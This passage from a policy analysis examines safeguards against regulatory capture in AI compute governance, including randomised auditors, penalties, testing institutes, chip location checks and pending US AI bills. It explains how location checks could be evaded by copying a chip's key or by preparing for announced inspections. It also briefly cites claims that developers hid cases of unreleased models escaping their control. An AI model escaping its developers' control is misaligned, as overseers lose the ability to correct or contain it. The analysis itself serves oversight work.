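Data-centre records could help check developers' counts, since large training runs use a lot of electricity. The EU already collects some of these records for a different purpose. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their floor area, installed power, energy and water use, and reuse of waste heat each year. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a data centre with roughly 400 of these chips would reach the threshold.

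The operators must publish this information themselves, except for trade secrets and other confidential details. The EU makes only aggregate data from its database public. Operators do not have to disclose which chips they have, how many, or who rents them.

An AI regulator could use a site's installed power alone to estimate how much computing a developer could do there. A site with 20 megawatts of computing equipment could hold about 15,000 H100s, which at 50 percent utilisation would reach 10^25 operations in about 16 days. Officials could use such figures to list the sites where a developer might have crossed that threshold, but not to show that it had, because the chips might have been used to answer customers' questions. They would need the tenant's name and the chips' running time to investigate further. Under BIS's 2024 plan, the US government would have received the location and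 total computing power of the largest clusters, but not of sites this small.

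## Safeguards against capture and the evidence for each

A regulator that depends on companies for its facts can change who checks those facts, penalise companies for false reports, measure more for itself, or write rules that require less information. Researchers have tested the first of these in a large randomised trial, though most of the companies in it were textile mills. The case for the others rests on theory, past failures and experience in other industries.

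### Auditors that the company neither chooses nor pays

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The protections were strong on paper. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile mill cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

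*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment that moved about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a different audit system for two years. The table compares both audit systems with the tests that BIS requires for chips sold to China under its January 2026 Federal Register rule.

| | Old audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits | Chip tests |
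|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker | The plant | The researchers, at random | The exporter |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees | The rule allows a fee but does not say who pays it |
| Who repeats the work | Nobody | Engineering colleges, unannounced, for 20% of readings | BIS, if it chooses to |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the worst quarter | None |
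| Threat | Loss of certification | Loss of certification | Loss of qualification |

To check the old audits, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at plants that had stayed in the old system. About 29 percent of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93 percent of plants within the limit, while the repeat measurements showed 41 percent within it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have attracted attention.

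Across all pollutants, about 44 percent of the repeat readings broke the limit, so the old auditors hid roughly two thirds of the violations. Auditors in the reformed system hid about one in seven. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also hid fewer violations under the reformed one, so better firms joining the new system cannot explain the improvement. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Plants had reason to take an honest report seriously, since the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of them in the year before the trial.

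Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of central pay or repeat checks. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Some false reporting also continued, with auditors in the reformed system still putting 39 percent of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

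Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, yet they filed false reports for more than a decade. BIS's power to disqualify a laboratory is therefore weak protection if nobody repeats the laboratory's work. A Gujarat-style reform would help less with chip speed, which Nvidia publishes and any customer could test, than with the exporter's figures on American shipments and delivery dates. BIS could assign accounting firms to exporters at random, pay them from a fee on all applicants, and have another firm repeat a fifth of the work. The scheme would be weaker if only two or three firms could do the job and each also wanted Nvidia as a regular client.

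*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given leading AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers can choose among auditors and negotiate the price, they will have the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent Senate leaders a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups asking for mandatory, independent audits.

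The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill doesn't include it, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree, according to Mendelsohn (2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). News From The States reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

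An auditor can be independent of the company and still have an agenda. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members fear an AI catastrophe. Repeat checks would help with this too, because they expose evaluators who exaggerate a danger as well as those who hide one.

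### Reporting duties and penalties for false statements

A penalty deters a false report if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the company gains from lying. Suppose that understating a model's training computation would save a developer $20 million in compliance costs. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter it even if the state always found out. The EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million, which would be enough if the chance of being caught were above one in 15. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so in practice the chance would have to be higher.

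The EU's AI Act also gives the European Commission ways to raise that chance. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate the developer's model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is a separate ground for a fine. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether their reports have become more accurate.

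California relies more on insiders. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who runs the training cluster and knows how much computation a model used. The law also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would find it easier to claim this exemption if it had avoided learning an unfavourable fact.

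Experience in other fields suggests that legal duties alone do little when nobody can check the reported figures. Gujarat's auditors faced loss of certification, and German banks needed supervisors' approval for their risk models, yet the auditors' figures favoured the clients who paid them and the banks' figures favoured the banks. Statements under oath have a better record in chip policy. Huang, who had denied that there was evidence of diversion, acknowledged smuggling when Congress questioned him. The oath may have prompted the change, but by then prosecutors had brought several cases, which made his earlier denial much harder to defend.

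Overlapping duties can make false reports riskier. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Officials could compare filings and catch a developer that gives the states conflicting accounts. But if every state accepts the same unverified document, the extra filings add no protection. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

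### Testing institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both test AI models directly. A company gains less from presenting only its best results if it knows that officials will run their own tests.

The institutes have the most freedom when they test models that anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and found that they trailed leading American models in performance, cost and security. It needed no company's permission, and its results bear on how close China is to the American frontier, a subject on which Nvidia and its critics both make claims that serve their own interests. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad and so had its own reasons to welcome the result. Because the models are public, other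 researchers can repeat the tests.

For unreleased models, both institutes depend largely on companies' cooperation. A developer can decide which version to share, for how long, and whether testers see its internal results. An institute that publishes a damaging report may have more trouble getting access next time. According to the theory of verifiable disclosure, officials should treat a refusal as bad news, but an institute that wants to keep good relations with developers may be reluctant to make a refusal public.

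### Location checks in chips

The Chip Security Act, which may become law as part of the annual defence bill, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Companies could comply through inspections, their own attestations, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America.

The signal method relies on the speed of light. A server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost twice that far away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look more distant.

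To fake a location, the smuggler would have to copy the chip's key and answer from a machine near Singapore. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead, and this method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

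Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, assessed five ways to check a chip's location, including mail-in and video inspections and inventory software. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explains that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals passed. The team then simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. This result depends on the assumed costs and smuggling rates, since nobody has yet run a signal network at full scale. Feldgoise also says that signals have serious limitations, and would keep inspections for following up leads.

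Critics think the network could create new weaknesses. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) notes that it would need between 39 and 500 servers around the world, which attackers could overload or deceive. The network would also add an outside connection to the part of the chip that protects customers' data. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in 1994. Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill rules out requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. That answers the fear of deliberate government control, but engineers would still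 have to show that the added connection is secure.

The Chip Security Act leaves companies some ways to comply without much outside checking, such as attestation, which is a form of self-certification. Its inspections might also be weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not say they must be unannounced. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their pollution audits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues thought some might have run their pollution controls harder on the day. A smuggler with notice could bring servers back, or rent some, before an inspection.

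The committee's text also requires checks only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Chipmakers know best what is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia privately assured Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, but never in writing. Foster, a former particle physicist, had designed chips, and independent experts also told reporters that the technology was available, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. A legislator without that background might not have known to press the point, and BIS cannot easily cite an unwritten assurance when it drafts the rule.

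The US government has at least one way to detect chip smuggling without chipmakers' help. According to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. Trackers can provide evidence about a particular route, but because officials choose suspicious shipments, the results are weak evidence of how common smuggling is overall. Smugglers who know of the tactic can also search the boxes. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes further methods that governments could introduce within about a year.

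### Independent estimates

Officials can compare a company's figures with outside estimates. Epoch AI publishes data on chips, on the computation used to train models, and on large data centres, which it studies partly through satellite images and building permits. In 2024, BIS used Epoch's list of models to assess a reporting threshold.

Wide error ranges limit what can be concluded from such figures. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power is more than five times the bottom, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators have found 100,000 chips and half of all smuggled chips go undetected, the total is 200,000. If nine tenths go undetected, it is a million. Estimates of training computation are also rough. Even for the models it knows best, Epoch AI expects its estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of about three, so a model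 that it puts at 1.5 × 10^25 operations could be well below the EU's threshold or far above it. The Commission can use such an estimate to decide which developer to ask, but still needs the developer's answer.

Estimates can also change sharply, as CNAS's did between its 2023 and 2025 reports on smuggling. Smuggling may have grown quickly, or the earlier estimate may have been far too low. Companies can make such estimates less accurate by publishing less data, and Nvidia has stopped reporting its Singapore revenue. The estimates are therefore most reliable when they use evidence that companies cannot hide, such as the size and power supply of a data centre.

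Epoch AI also has funding ties to AI labs. Its largest funder has been the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic favours tight chip controls. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build a difficult mathematics benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only later. Neither tie shows that Epoch AI's chip estimates are wrong, and because Epoch AI publishes its methods, a sceptical official can change the assumptions and see how the estimates change. Governments could fund estimates with fewer such ties, though a ministry that does so may also have a preferred answer.

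### Companies on opposite sides

Companies in the industry disagree about chip policy. Chipmakers want to sell to China, while Anthropic wants tight controls that would hold back Chinese competitors. Cloud companies buy the same chips and would benefit if American buyers had priority. In October 2025 the Senate approved that priority despite an industry campaign to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Microsoft had backed the measure publicly and Amazon had done so privately.

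This rivalry meets Milgrom and Roberts's conditions for rival informants when the question is delivery times. A cloud company knows when it ordered its chips, what date Nvidia promised, and when they arrived, and it could show BIS the documents. But Nvidia decides which customers get scarce chips, so cloud companies may not want to testify against it. BIS could reduce that risk by asking every large buyer for the same records, so that none has to volunteer.

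The dispute over chip smuggling shows how rivalry between companies can fail as a safeguard when neither side provides good data. In April 2025 Anthropic told the government that smugglers had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy belly and packed graphics cards with live lobsters. Customs officers had reported both cases, but they involved small numbers of ordinary parts. Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales". Smuggling was happening, as Anthropic said, but Nvidia was right that these methods could not move many servers. Officials could not have learned from either company's argument how many AI chips were reaching China. Nvidia's count of the servers at Megaspeed would have been much more useful to them, but Anthropic did not have it.

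Rivals may also become partners. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic has continued to argue for export controls, but officials cannot assume that rivals will always oppose each other.

Other companies can also gain a stake in compute policy. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by ASF and GeoComply, urged Congress to pass the bill of that name. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it has as much reason to call tracking easy as the chipmakers have to call it infeasible. Officials can learn from this disagreement if they can make each side show test results.

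The table shows which companies would gain from revealing various facts. It is a judgement based on their commercial interests.

| Fact | Who gains if officials know | Who gains from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Delays to American orders | Cloud companies and AI developers waiting for chips | Chipmakers selling to China |
| Smuggled chips | Developers competing with Chinese ones; sellers of tracking technology | Smugglers, and any chipmaker or server maker that profits from the sales |
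| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Developers competing with them | Data-centre operators and chipmakers |
| Computation that developers leave out of their counts | Hardly anyone in the industry | Most large developers |
| Dangerous behaviour by unreleased models | Hardly anyone in the industry, except in a dispute | Most large developers |

Rivalry offers little protection on the last two facts, because a developer that exposed a competitor's unreported incident would invite questions about its own. ARI's coalition told the Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Officials need auditors, employees or their own tests to learn these facts, since a competitor's complaint may come too late.

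### Contact records, cooling-off periods and independent funding

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried about influence that does not depend on a particular false claim. Ten of the 17 mentioned academic capture, in which industry shapes research, and seven mentioned cultural capture, in which officials come to share the outlook of people whose status they admire. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter transparency and ethics rules, independent funding, more technical expertise in government and civil society, and better access for groups outside the industry. Their study did not test whether these measures work.

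A public record of meetings can deter officials from hearing only one side and lets opponents respond sooner. The Federal Reserve logged its meetings, yet companies that met with it still gained far more than others when it published its rules. Libgober could find this pattern only because the logs existed, so records may help people detect influence more than they reduce it. BIS has no general duty to keep a public log of meetings about its chip rules. If it did, companies could call the White House or the Treasury instead, so a useful rule would have to cover every office that helps write the controls. It would also have to record what companies claimed, because a list of Teter's calls to Lutnick would show access but not whether they discussed Huawei's output.

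Cooling-off periods make former officials wait before lobbying their old colleagues. Federal law already imposes a one-year wait on many senior officials. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator earned less after that senator left office, which suggests that personal access is valuable and that suspending it should have some effect. But former officials can advise a company on strategy without contacting the agency, and many who do this never register as lobbyists.

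The waiting period also changes how officials behave before they leave. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, used federal payroll records to study post-employment restrictions that begin above a certain salary. It found an unusual number of staff earning just below that salary, apparently to stay free to take outside jobs. Those officials also tended to issue fewer and less costly rules. This is evidence that future jobs matter to regulators, and that a sharp cut-off encourages people to stay under it, much as chip designers keep products under export-control thresholds. A longer ban would also make hiring harder at BIS, which already struggles to recruit engineers who can earn more in industry.

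The case for publicly funding independent experts rests more on theory than on direct evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole's model favours paying advocates on both sides, and companies already pay for their own. *Hall of Mirrors* shows why it helps to know who funds a supporting comment. Nobody has measured whether publicly funded experts would change chip rules. They could fail if they relied on the companies for data or lost their budget after an unwelcome finding.

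### Rules that need less private information

A regulator can also reduce its dependence on companies by writing a simpler rule. Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia's records of its American shipments determine how many chips it may send to China. To enforce a fixed cap of 500,000 chips, BIS would need only a count of exports, which it can get because an American laboratory must review every shipment first. But the cap would stay the same even if American computing power doubled, and companies would lobby over its size.

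A wide safety margin works in a similar way. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, where the loosest safe limit could lie anywhere, a limit of 0.5 allows dangerous chips across an average of 0.125 of the scale and blocks harmless ones across the same amount. Tightening the limit to 0.25 cuts the first average to 0.031 but raises the second to 0.281. The regulator can choose a margin without information from the company, but it must judge how much worse it is to allow a dangerous chip than to block a harmless one.

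A wide safety margin makes chips designed just below the limit less dangerous, though it does not stop companies from designing them. Nvidia built the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits and would presumably have done the same with lower ones. A strict default also gives companies a reason to present evidence when they think a rule is too tight. The EU, for example, presumes that a large model poses systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. Companies will choose evidence that helps them, so officials still need someone who can assess it.

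Dickinson would go further and rely on general law, such as liability for harm, instead of technology-specific rules. After an injury, a court can examine what happened and compel both sides to produce documents, so lawmakers do not have to predict how the technology will develop. This suits some AI accidents better than chip exports. If China's military trained a model on diverted chips, the people it harmed would have little chance of tracing the chips or proving what the model contributed.

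### Who evaluates whom in the pending bills

As of early December 2026, three main proposals in Congress would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of one, the SAFE AI Act, published their plans in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Anthropic had separately been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October and The Next Web then described. The table draws on The Next Web's description and on Hashim and colleagues.

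| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the government could do | Main opening for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Evaluators have no binding federal standard to apply |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before release | A short-staffed agency may accept evaluators' reports without checking them |
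| SAFE AI Act | Government staff placed inside companies | Set safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Staff may grow close to the company; most measures would start after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Block a model only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer holds much of the evidence that the government would need |

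Who hires evaluators, who pays them and who repeats their tests matter more than whether they are called independent. Licensing evaluators would not be enough, since Gujarat recertified its auditors every two years and still received false reports. A federal regulator could assign verification organisations at random, pay them from a levy on developers, and have CAISI repeat some of their tests without warning. That would combine the private evaluators in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills with some of the government testing in the SAFE AI Act.

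Government evaluators inside a company would see more than outsiders could, but they might come to depend on the company's staff for explanations and adopt their view of what is normal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each can stay at one site. The SAFE AI Act would need a similar rule, and enough pay to keep evaluators from using the post to get hired by the company. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would give developers a reason to look for problems even when no evaluator is watching.

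Anthropic's draft has the clearest effect on the balance of information, because the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent using facts that the developer knows best. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic may sincerely want to protect developers from arbitrary bans, which officials could impose if they misused their power. Lawmakers could address that concern by letting developers appeal quickly while still requiring them to prove that their model is safe. The leak let other groups criticise the draft before it became a bill, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

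Congress could also oversee BIS more actively. Democrats, who will take control in January, have called for renewed oversight of chip exports, according to MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls* (2026). Hearings can produce testimony under oath, but they depend on political interest and usually happen after the chips have been sold.

### Comparing the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards for compute policy as a whole, first by the strength of the evidence behind them and then by how hard they are to evade. A low-ranked safeguard can still be the best one for a particular fact.

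| Rank | Safeguard | Strength of the evidence | Ease of evasion | Likeliest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays | Strong, from one randomised trial in another industry | Hard, if someone repeats the checks | Offer the auditor other business |
| 2 | Government measurement | Good for chip speed and downloadable models; mostly simulations for location checks | Hard for speed; moderate for location and unreleased models | Copy a chip's key, or restrict access to a model |
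| 3 | Simple ceilings and wide margins | Moderate, from theory and the record of redesigned chips | Moderate | Design just below the limit, or lobby to raise it |
| 4 | Reporting duties with penalties | Mixed; reports stayed biased in Gujarat and German banking | Easy where nobody can check the figure | Avoid learning the fact, or choose a favourable definition |
| 5 | Rival informants | Limited, from theory and a few disputes over chips | Easy where rivals share an interest | Keep quiet, or turn a rival into a partner |
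| 6 | Independent estimates | Limited; useful for finding whom to question, but with wide errors | Easy for many facts, hard for large buildings | Stop publishing the figures that estimates rely on |
| 7 | Contact records, cooling-off periods and independent funding | Weak; some effects on behaviour, but little evidence of better rules | Easy | Use unregistered advisers, or approach another office |
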